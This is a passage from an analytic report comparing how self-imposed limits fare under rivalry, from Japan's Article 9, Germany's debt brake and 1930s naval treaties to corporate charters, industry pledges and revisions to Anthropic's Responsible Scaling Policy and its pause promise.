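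### Hollow text or real restraint

Critics who call Article 9 hollow have strong evidence. Japan's constitution forbids war potential, but the country has one of the world's larger military budgets and is deploying missiles with a range of about 1,000 kilometres. Even the ceiling on military spending, set at 1 per cent of national output, let the budget grow as fast as the economy.

But defenders of Article 9 can point out that the Self-Defense Forces have never fought a battle. South Korea, another American ally, had about 50,000 troops in Vietnam at the height of the war, while Japan sent none. In the Gulf War of 1991 Japan contributed about $13 billion and no combat troops. The remaining limits still matter enough that the Japan Innovation Party, Takaichi's coalition partner, wants a constitutional amendment to lift the last restrictions on collective self-defence.

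The alliance with the United States makes it hard to credit Article 9 with this restraint. American forces and nuclear weapons have protected Japan since the occupation, so Japan could hold back while the United States matched its rivals. In *Pacifism or Passing the Buck?* (2004), the political scientist Jennifer Lind argued that Japan had relied on the United States as far as it could and built up its own forces when that protection looked less certain or threats grew. On this view, Japan might have spent little on its military even without Article 9.

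West Germany is a rough comparison for Japan. It also lost the war, had American protection and faced the Soviet Union, yet it spent around 3 per cent of GDP on defence in the early 1980s, three times Japan's share. American protection alone therefore doesn't explain why Japan spent only 1 per cent. Geography could account for much of the difference, because West Germany faced Soviet divisions across a land border, while sea separated Japan from the Soviet Union.

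The United States also pressed Japan to rearm. In the early 1950s American officials wanted a Japanese army of more than 300,000, and Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida cited the constitution as a reason to refuse. American pressure continued in the 1980s and again in 2026, when the Japanese press published *Pentagon Official Calls for Higher Japan Defense Spending* (2026) that December. Much of the pressure that Article 9 withstood came from an ally that would go on protecting Japan even if it refused. Article 9 probably helped keep Japanese troops out of American wars, but it is much weaker evidence that a country without a protector would keep such a limit while a rival armed.

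### Germany's debt brake

Germany's limit applied to borrowing in general, so it made rearmament harder to pay for, along with other spending. Since 2009 the constitution has capped the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for booms and recessions) at 0.35 per cent of GDP. Changing this "debt brake" requires two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states, but no referendum.

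At first the brake did not restrain the federal government, which borrowed nothing on balance from 2014 to 2019 even though the rule allowed a small amount. From 2020 the government needed to borrow far more, and parliament suspended the brake for four years in a row, using an emergency clause that requires only a majority of the Bundestag's members. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court, which the government does not control, stopped it from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The brake was now clearly restraining the government. The ruling left a gap in its finances, and the governing coalition fell apart a year later in a dispute over the budget.

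Military pressure led Germany to loosen its debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing, for defence. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and by early June the Bundestag had voted to amend the constitution to allow a €100 billion defence fund outside the brake. In early 2025 the United States cast doubt on its commitment to defend Europe. Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats had just won an election on a programme that kept the debt brake, but on 4 March they and the Social Democrats announced that they would exempt all defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from it. The Bundestag approved the amendment on 18 March and the Bundesrat on 21 March, 17 days after the announcement.

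The parties hurried because of the two-thirds rule: in the newly elected Bundestag, the far-right AfD and the Left together held more than a third of the seats and could have blocked the change. The old Bundestag had not yet dissolved, so the parties called it back to vote. They still needed the Greens, who agreed in return for €100 billion for the energy transition from a new €500 billion investment fund, according to Reporter.gr's *Γερμανία*. The fund was supposed to pay for additional projects, but a year later the economic institute ifo estimated that 95 per cent of what the government had borrowed through it had not gone into new investment. Another institute, IW, put the share at 86 per cent.

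A supermajority requirement protects a limit as long as enough parties oppose changing it, but a foreign threat can unite them in favor of the change. Suppose a change needs the support of three parties, and in peacetime each has a one-in-three chance of supporting it, independently of the others. All three will agree once in 27 attempts. If an invasion raises each party's chance to nine in ten, they will agree nearly three times in four. Rivalry therefore weakens a supermajority rule at the same time as it makes the limit harder to keep, whereas an ordinary dispute over taxes may leave the parties as divided as before.

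The exemption allows far more borrowing than the basic limit does. Insider.gr's *Γερμανικό φρένο χρέους* puts 1 per cent of GDP at about €45 billion on 2024 figures, so the basic allowance of 0.35 per cent is about €16 billion. The draft budget for 2027 includes €130.1 billion for defence, aid to Ukraine and related security spending, according to The Telegraph India's *German draft budget sets core defence spending*. If all of this counts towards the exemption, Germany could borrow the part above 1 per cent of GDP, about €85 billion, outside the brake. That is more than five times the basic allowance. Krebs and Weber, in *Germany’s Incoming Government Has Embraced Military Keynesianism*, objected that an exemption confined to military spending wasted a chance to invest in the country's economic future.

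German federal borrowing was €50.5 billion in 2024, and the government planned to borrow more than €203 billion in 2027. It expected defence spending to reach 3.1 per cent of GDP in 2027 and 3.7 per cent in 2030, according to *Kész, tényleg vége híres a fiskális szigornak* (2026) in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. The planned rise in borrowing suggests that the debt brake was holding borrowing down by 2024, but it doesn't show that the brake held down defence spending in the previous decade, when governments chose to borrow less than it allowed.

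### The naval escalator clauses

The naval treaties of the 1930s had escape clauses from the start. Under the London treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines until the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept these limits, and Germany was not a party. Britain could therefore be bound while its European neighbours built freely.

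Article 21, known as the escalator clause, let a party build extra tonnage if it believed that building by an outsider had materially affected its security. The party had to announce how much it needed and give its reasons, and the other two could then increase the same category of ship in proportion. The treaty text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, leaves the judgement of need to the party that wants to build.

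Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Hitler was then building a navy that the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden, as Time explained that year. Japan wanted some of its matching increase to be in submarines, but the United States objected. Japan then invoked the clause itself to keep 15,000 tons of ageing submarines, according to Papers Past's *NAVAL FREEDOM*, a newspaper report from the following January. American officials conceded, in a statement published by the US Office of the Historian, that Japan was the sole judge of its own needs. The treaty was about to expire, so little was at stake, but the episode shows how easily a party could use a clause that let it decide when its own limit had become too strict.

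Japan walked out of the negotiations for the next treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936. The treaty set no limit on the number of ships, but it restricted battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns and required each party to share its building plans in advance. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows how the drafters prepared for Japan to stay out. If either Japan or Italy, which had both signed the Washington treaty of 1922 but not this one, did not accept the gun limit by April 1937, the limit would automatically rise to 16 inches. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, Article 25 let each party exceed them too. A party that wanted to do this first had to notify the others, explain its plans, and then spend three months in talks aimed at keeping the excess as small as possible.

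Japan refused the 14-inch limit on guns, and the limit rose to 16 inches. Britain had already begun the first ships of its King George V class. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the limits of 14 inches and 35,000 tons had been the main problem for the class. All five ships went to war with 14-inch guns, while the Americans, who started their new battleships later, fitted 16-inch guns. Britain ended up with smaller guns because it had kept to the limit before knowing whether Japan would.

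The release from the size limit came in 1938. Japan was rumoured to be building battleships of 43,000 tons. Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938) records Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden telling Parliament that Britain, France and the United States had asked Japan on 5 February for explicit assurances that such reports were false. Japan refused. The three governments had no proof, so they treated the refusal as confirmation. In a March 1938 telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, American Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed saying this openly in the formal notice.

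Britain and the United States gave notice at the end of March. France said it would stay within 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*, a report published on 2 April. The report also quotes Japanese naval circles as saying that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did. Japan had already laid down the *Yamato* the previous November. She carried 18-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons, so the rumours had understated her size by about a third.

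Hull had told his ambassador that the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of accepting a new upper limit, but after three months of talks it accepted one. On 30 June 1938 the three parties signed a protocol that raised the maximum to 45,000 tons, more than Britain had wanted. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) reports that Britain announced it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, hoped the other European powers would do the same, and signed a similar protocol with Germany that day. Italy joined in December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The new limit lasted until war broke out in September 1939.

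The duty to consult probably helped to turn a complete release into a partial one. It could not restrain Japan, which had accepted no limit and was already building a ship nearly 20,000 tons over the new limit. A conditional commitment like this, similar to the AI policies that lapse when rivals move ahead, protects those who keep it from falling far behind, but it lets the most determined builder set the pace of the competition.

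### Comparing the routes

| | Japan: helping an ally under attack | Germany: borrowing for defence | Naval treaty: battleship size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route** | Reinterpretation | Amendment | Built-in release |
| **Who had to agree** | The cabinet, then ordinary majorities in parliament | Two-thirds of both houses | Nobody, after notice and three months of talks |
| **Time taken** | 18 months from Abe's taking office to the cabinet decision | 17 days from announcement to final vote | Under five months from the first demand to the protocol |
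| **Limit afterwards** | Force only when Japan's survival is at stake | No cap on borrowing for defence above 1% of GDP | 45,000 tons instead of 35,000 |

Germany used a more demanding procedure than the other governments, yet it finished first. The procedure did influence which route each government took. German politicians tried to get around the debt brake with emergency declarations and special funds until the Constitutional Court made that riskier, and by 2025 an amendment was the safest way to borrow as much as they wanted. Japan's Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional, so Abe could reinterpret the constitution and avoid a referendum he might have lost.

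Outsiders could also learn more from some routes than from others. Germany's amendment and the naval protocol each produced a public text containing a number, and the naval powers also had to give reasons. Japan's cabinet replaced a flat prohibition with a test of national survival that future cabinets will judge for themselves. Citizens would find it harder to agree that a cabinet had broken the new rule than the old one.

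None of these limits is a pure example of self-binding under military rivalry. Occupiers drafted Article 9, the debt brake was about public finance, and the naval limits were part of a bargain. The three cases still disprove the claim that a two-thirds rule will hold a limit in place against a serious threat. A limit can also change conduct before it gives way, as the naval limits did by affecting which guns Britain put on its battleships. But these cases cannot be used to estimate how often limits fail, because they are well known largely for how their limits gave way.

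A fairer sample would include Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1948 and banned a standing army in its constitution the next year. In 1955, rebels backed by neighbouring Nicaragua invaded. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, which helped end the attack. The country has never restored its army, and like Japan, it kept its limit with outside help.

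## Company charters and industry pledges outside AI

Unlike a state, a company is subject to courts that can void its contracts or dissolve it. In the nineteenth-century United States, judges used these powers to enforce limits on what companies could do. Most industry pledges of recent decades have lacked this kind of enforcement.

### Charters that confined a company to its business

To form a corporation, American investors needed a state charter that named a purpose, such as running a railway or making cotton cloth. In *Thomas v. Railroad Company* (1879), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company has only the powers its charter confers. A railway in that case had leased out its entire line without the power to do so, which made the lease void. Lawyers call such acts ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". In *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891), Pullman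 had leased another company's business and enjoyed the benefits, but the court refused to make it pay what it owed under the lease because the other company had no power to grant one.

Investors wrote the purpose clause themselves, so it was partly a self-binding commitment, but the states required one and often added their own limits. *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* (Lamoreaux, 2023) gives many examples. Massachusetts capped a manufacturer's capital at $200,000 in 1851, and Wyoming's constitution of 1889 restricted each company to one general line of business. Companies also couldn't buy shares in other companies unless a statute allowed it, which made it hard to grow by takeover.

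Legislators expected the threat of dissolution to keep companies within their charters, so hardly any officials checked that they complied. Standard Oil, an Ohio company, got around the ban on owning other companies by having shareholders of the refineries it took over hand their shares to a board of trustees, which Standard's officers dominated. By the early 1880s this arrangement, known as a trust, gave Standard control of about 90 per cent of the country's refiners.

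State attorneys general could challenge a trust without proving that it harmed competition, since they only had to show that a member company had exceeded its charter. They usually won, but winning did not always change much. In 1892, Ohio's Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to leave its trust, and the company evaded the order.

### When states compete to grant charters

To raise tax revenue, New Jersey changed its law in 1888 to let companies merge easily and hold shares in one another. A company could take out a charter there and do all its business elsewhere. *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) describes New York's response. The state abolished its $5 million ceiling on capital in 1890 because companies were leaving for New Jersey. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, arguing that the company would otherwise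 go there. Companies kept leaving, and in the first seven months of 1899 New Jersey chartered 1,336 corporations with more than $2 billion of authorised capital.

Delaware joined the competition that year with *An Act Providing a General Corporation Law*, which let any three people form a corporation for "any lawful business". New Jersey tightened its antitrust laws in 1913 but, Lamoreaux reports, soon backtracked for fear of losing charter revenue to Delaware. In 1967 Delaware allowed companies to state their purpose as "any lawful act or activity". According to *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause*, many people now see purpose clauses as relics.

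Brandeis dissented in *Louis K Liggett Co v Lee* (1933), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. The majority let Florida charge a higher rate to owners of more stores but struck down an extra charge on chains with stores in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld the whole tax. He described the states' competition for company charters as a race "not of diligence but of laxity." He argued that the big industrial states had abandoned their limits on companies because they concluded that limits were futile when any company could get a charter elsewhere, and that they might as well keep the revenue, not because they thought the limits were wrong.

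Companies competed to outgrow their rivals, and states competed to charter the companies. The competition among states mattered more to whether the limits survived, because it let a company choose who would enforce them. Even if New York had protected its ceiling with the strictest amendment procedure in the country, General Electric could have avoided the ceiling by filing papers in New Jersey.

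Lamoreaux thinks historians have greatly exaggerated this race to the bottom. Fifteen years after New Jersey's change, only six states let companies own shares in other companies and only thirteen had made mergers easier. Twenty-two still limited how long a charter could last, twenty-one regulated borrowing and seven capped capital. Illinois did not allow companies to own shares in others until 1919, and California did not until 1931. States also responded to companies that left by requiring outside companies to obey local rules if they wanted to do business locally. All seven industrial states she examined had such a law by 1897.

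She also disputes that states were powerless because big companies could move their operations. States were most likely to cut back their prosecutions of trusts where large companies had the most plant and equipment, which they could not easily move. Western states, where farmers had more political influence, kept prosecuting for longer. On her account, the limits weakened mainly through politics within each state.

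Brandeis's own chronology supports her in one respect, because charters for "any lawful purpose" were common from about 1875, well before New Jersey's reform, so competition from New Jersey cannot have started the loosening. But a state could keep its limits for decades and still fail to restrain the companies that most wanted to grow. The seven largest trusts in 1904 all held New Jersey charters. The companies that stayed under the strict laws were probably those with the least need to escape them, so the number of states with limits is a poor measure of how much the limits restrained companies.

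### Responsible Care

In October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The association acted because public opinion of the industry was worsening. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds that trade associations adopt them in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

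King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used emissions reports that 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to file with the government between 1987 and 1996. The program had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large companies and owned about a third of the facilities.

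Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to those with a lower threshold for reporting spills. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of product. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty, and its company counted as improving if the excess shrank from one year to the next.

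Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the main model, but not in a stricter one that compared each company with itself over time. The stricter model provided little evidence because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to conclude that membership made companies worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

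Emissions across the whole industry, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly 50 per cent over the decade. So a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that the programme had not caused. Progress sped up after 1990 across the industry as a whole, but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public pressure at the companies outside it.

Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies rather than cautious ones, perhaps because the dirtier ones had the most to gain from the industry's endorsement. King and Lenox adjusted for how dirty each company was at the start, but they acknowledge another possible explanation. If members reported their emissions more carefully, they would have looked dirtier than they were in 1990 and had fewer easy improvements left to make.

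The programme had almost no means of punishing a member that ignored it, and one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and antitrust law made it risky for competitors to penalise one another.

In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxic emissions by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants. But in a companion study, they estimated that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers,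 while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Managers who learned how to prevent accidents therefore had reason to do so with little outside enforcement.

### Audits and expulsion

Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, faced a much stronger threat. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which shut one plant down. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation shielded them from much of the usual competition, so its success may owe as much to weak competitive pressure as to strong sanctions.

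The possibility of expulsion may change which companies join a self-regulation programme. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) describes adverse selection, where bad performers join for cover, as one of the main obstacles to these programmes. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. The forest industry's programme, which had expelled members that did not comply, avoided this problem. Four programmes in different industries are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference.

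Evidence on audits comes mainly from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires inspection by an outside auditor. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied roughly 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after correcting for the fact that facilities choose whether to apply. This is better than the record of unaudited Responsible Care, although ISO 14001 auditors check a company's procedures and do not limit its pollution.

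By 2002, Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* credits King and Lenox's research with helping to bring about the reform. It also reports that the more effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or from governments that threaten to regulate.

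### What became of the 2020 emissions targets

Companies that set climate targets also choose the deadline and usually how they report the result. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Eighty-eight (9 per cent) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31 per cent) disappeared. That left 633 (61 per cent) that the study could count as successes.

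A pledge that disappears is what the first section called a quiet lapse. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes an example from Finnair, Finland's national airline. Finnair had a climate target for 2020, but its financial statements that year did not mention it. The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

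When companies announced targets for 2020, they received better press coverage and higher scores from firms that rate environmental performance. When a company failed to meet its target, Jiang and colleagues detected no significant change in its share price, press coverage, environmental scores or number of environmental proposals from shareholders. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. In the earlier model, this means the later loss L was close to zero, so a company needed very little reason to give up on its target.

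For this reason the study provides little evidence about competition. It does not measure what rivals were doing, and because failure carried no penalty, even mild pressure could have led companies to miss their targets. The successes are also hard to interpret. The pandemic cut production and travel in 2020, so some companies probably met their targets because they had less business. Others may have chosen targets they expected to meet anyway.

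### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A bank that refuses to lend to a coal company loses less business to its rivals if they refuse too, so banks tried making climate commitments together. In April 2021, 43 banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the support of the United Nations. The alliance asked members to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. More than 140 banks eventually joined.

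The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, after Donald Trump's election and before his inauguration. The main Canadian banks and several Japanese ones followed within months. In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance stopped work in October.

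The timing suggests that politics started the collapse. Membership had become riskier, whereas lending to oil companies did not suddenly become more profitable that December. Texas had passed a law in 2021 to keep state business from financial companies that boycott the energy industry. Republicans in Congress were investigating what they called a climate cartel, and in November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. This pressure targeted cooperation itself. An agreement among competitors can protect each of them from being undercut, but it also exposes them to antitrust claims that a bank acting alone would not face.

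Rivals' withdrawals had more influence on the later departures. When Barclays left in August, it said that most global banks had already gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. Whatever made the first banks leave, the commitment became less useful to each remaining bank as others withdrew.

Researchers disagree about how much the promises had changed bank lending. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, in *Business as Usual* (2024), found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted any more than other banks did. Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró (2022), studying a different set of climate commitments, found that committed banks lent less to companies with high emissions. If *Business as Usual* is right about the alliance's members, American banks suffered politically for a limit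 that mostly did not constrain their lending.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

The traders who buy most of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon made a joint promise that clearly restrained them. In 2006 Greenpeace published an investigation linking soy to deforestation, and McDonald's and other buyers in Europe pressed their suppliers to respond. The traders agreed not to buy soy from land cleared after July 2006, a cutoff they later moved to 2008. Satellite images showed which fields were new, so traders could not easily cheat.

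Holly Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (2015) that nearly 30 per cent of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1 per cent. Brazil was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly in those years, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the moratorium's effect. To address this, Robert Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) compared land suitable for soy with land that was not, both in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado savanna, where the moratorium did not apply. They estimated that the moratorium had prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in a decade, give or take 9,000.

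The moratorium did not cover all the clearing linked to soy. Traders kept buying soy from newly cleared land in the Cerrado, and farmers could plant soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared forest for new pasture elsewhere. But inside the Amazon the moratorium lasted nearly twenty years, even as demand from China grew. All the main traders had joined, so none could gain much by buying the banned soy, and all had European customers who might object.

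Farmers lost out under the soy moratorium because the traders refused soy even from land cleared legally, and Brazilian law allows many Amazon landowners to clear a fifth of their property. Farmers' organisations complained to politicians. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, passed a law withdrawing tax breaks from companies that joined agreements stricter than Brazilian law. In August 2025 officials at the national competition authority ordered the moratorium suspended as a possible cartel, but the authority's tribunal then postponed the order until 2026.

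The Mato Grosso law took effect on 1 January 2026. Within days Abiove, the trade association whose members include Cargill and Bunge, announced that it was leaving the moratorium, although legal challenges to the law were still before Brazil's Supreme Court. Traders that kept the promise had previously borne roughly the same costs as their rivals, but the law created competitive pressure because any trader that stayed would pay more tax than those that left.

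### Companies that foundations own

Some limits on companies have lasted far longer. Several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, belong wholly or partly to foundations. A founder gives a controlling stake to the foundation, which has no owners of its own, and writes a deed that usually tells it to keep control. The founder cannot take the shares back, and the foundation's board needs a public authority's consent to change the deed. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewery since the 1880s. (Some AI developers have also tried unusual ownership structures.)

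*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others. The foundation-owned ones changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. A foundation's deed requires something close to stable ownership, so that commitment seems to hold. The longer survival is harder to credit to the foundations, because founders choose which companies to give away and rarely choose failing ones.

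Suppose that 40 per cent of all companies close within twenty years, and that 10 per cent of the rest close in the following twenty, whoever owns them. If founders donate only companies that have already lasted twenty years to foundations, 90 per cent of the donated companies will reach the age of forty, compared with 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent of companies in general. Foundation ownership would appear to improve survival greatly even though it had no effect. A researcher could correct this error by comparing only companies that had reached the same age, but the comparison could still be biased because founders who give their companies away may also have run them more cautiously from the start.

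These deeds restrict who may control the company but leave it free to expand. At Carlsberg, the foundation loosened its ownership rule when the rule hindered expansion. Its charter had required it to own at least 51 per cent of the brewer's shares, which made it hard for Carlsberg to pay for acquisitions by issuing new ones, while other brewers were merging into much larger groups. In 2007 the foundation lowered the requirement to 25 per cent of the shares but kept the requirement that it hold a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg and Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle and divided it between them.

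A foundation may even press its company to compete harder. In October 2025, after the drug maker Eli Lilly had overtaken Novo Nordisk in the market for weight-loss drugs, the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's board about how fast to change course. The company's chairman and the other independent directors stepped down, and the foundation's chairman replaced him.

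## AI developers' promises to pause or hold back development

AI developers' promises to slow down provide little evidence, and what there is can be hard to interpret. Only a handful of companies made them, each on its own terms, and the technology changed so fast that comparing one year with the next can mislead. Anthropic's promise to pause was in force from September 2023 to February 2026, and the best-documented delay connected with it lasted about a week. In the nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic kept one model from the public for about four months and twice held up training for weeks. These longer delays are more likely to reflect how dangerous the models had become by 2026, which would have worried the company whatever it had promised, than any tendency of such promises to make developers less willing to pause.

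With so few cases, an observer can only judge each limit individually, using the five questions that range from whether it ruled out anything the developer would otherwise have done to whether the activity moved elsewhere.

### Anthropic's pause promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge. Each level required its own protections against misuse and theft. If Anthropic's models outgrew its protections, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", in the original wording quoted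 in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reports that in February 2025 safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei held the model back for nearly a week of tests, which found it less capable than staff had feared. He later called the decision painful. Anthropic did show restraint under competitive pressure, but only very briefly, and a cautious chief executive might have ordered the tests even without the policy.

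Anthropic kept rewriting the policy. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists these revisions, among others:

| Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic argues case by case that a model is far enough from danger, instead of using tests fixed in advance. Full assessments may be six months apart, up from three. |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic withdraws its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it develops models at the current level. |
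| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic replaces the general promise to pause with conditional ones. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic says it may pause even where no commitment requires it. |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that helps govern the company may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. |
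| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. |

The March 2025 entry records that Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to define level 4 tests before training a level 3 model, on the ground that its thresholds did not fall neatly into levels. An observer who read only the first and latest versions would have wrongly concluded that the promise had lapsed quietly.

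The May 2025 change looks worse because of its date. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections, so Anthropic eased the security standard just before it had to meet it, when the stricter version was about to become expensive. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That may be correct, but Anthropic could have made the same argument at any time since 2023.

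The weapons threshold also became harder to cross. In February 2026 it covered a model that could "significantly help" well-supported teams to make such weapons. By July it covered only a model that could substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the new wording matches the threat better. Redefining a threshold changes when the stronger precautions apply, and it attracts much less attention than repealing a promise.

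Some revisions made the policy stricter, including the one on the trust's power over outside reviews. But Anthropic published nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026, and Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* mentions another update in August. Ginsburg and Melton found that a formal approval procedure does little to protect a constitution where people regard amendment as routine, and the same is probably true of Anthropic's policy.

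### From a general promise to conditional ones

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did, while the new one starts from the total risk, which Anthropic cannot control alone.

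Anthropic has replaced its pause promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward them. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has missed them. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, argues that the pause promise was the only line in the policy that could have stopped a release, and that Anthropic replaced it with self-assessment.

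Anthropic's defenders reply that the old policy was never as firm as people believed. The company could always revise it, and earlier versions warned that it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But many of its staff seem to have thought the policy was binding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* mentions a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. If so, the promise helped Anthropic's reputation among the people it wanted to hire because they believed it was firmer than the text supported.

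The defenders are right about the text, but version 3.0 still changed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pause if its protections fell behind, and it would have had to announce and justify an exception. Under the new one, the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic finds that certain conditions hold:

| Situation | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
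| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor is careless | No delay |

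The last row describes the situation in which competitive pressure is greatest. Anthropic does not rule out pausing in that situation, and since April 2026 its policy has included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover. Anthropic could consider pausing without this statement, so it expresses an attitude but adds no obligation.

Much also depends on how "highly capable" is defined. Version 3.0 applied the term to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the definition had two alternative criteria. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend points to further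 acceleration.

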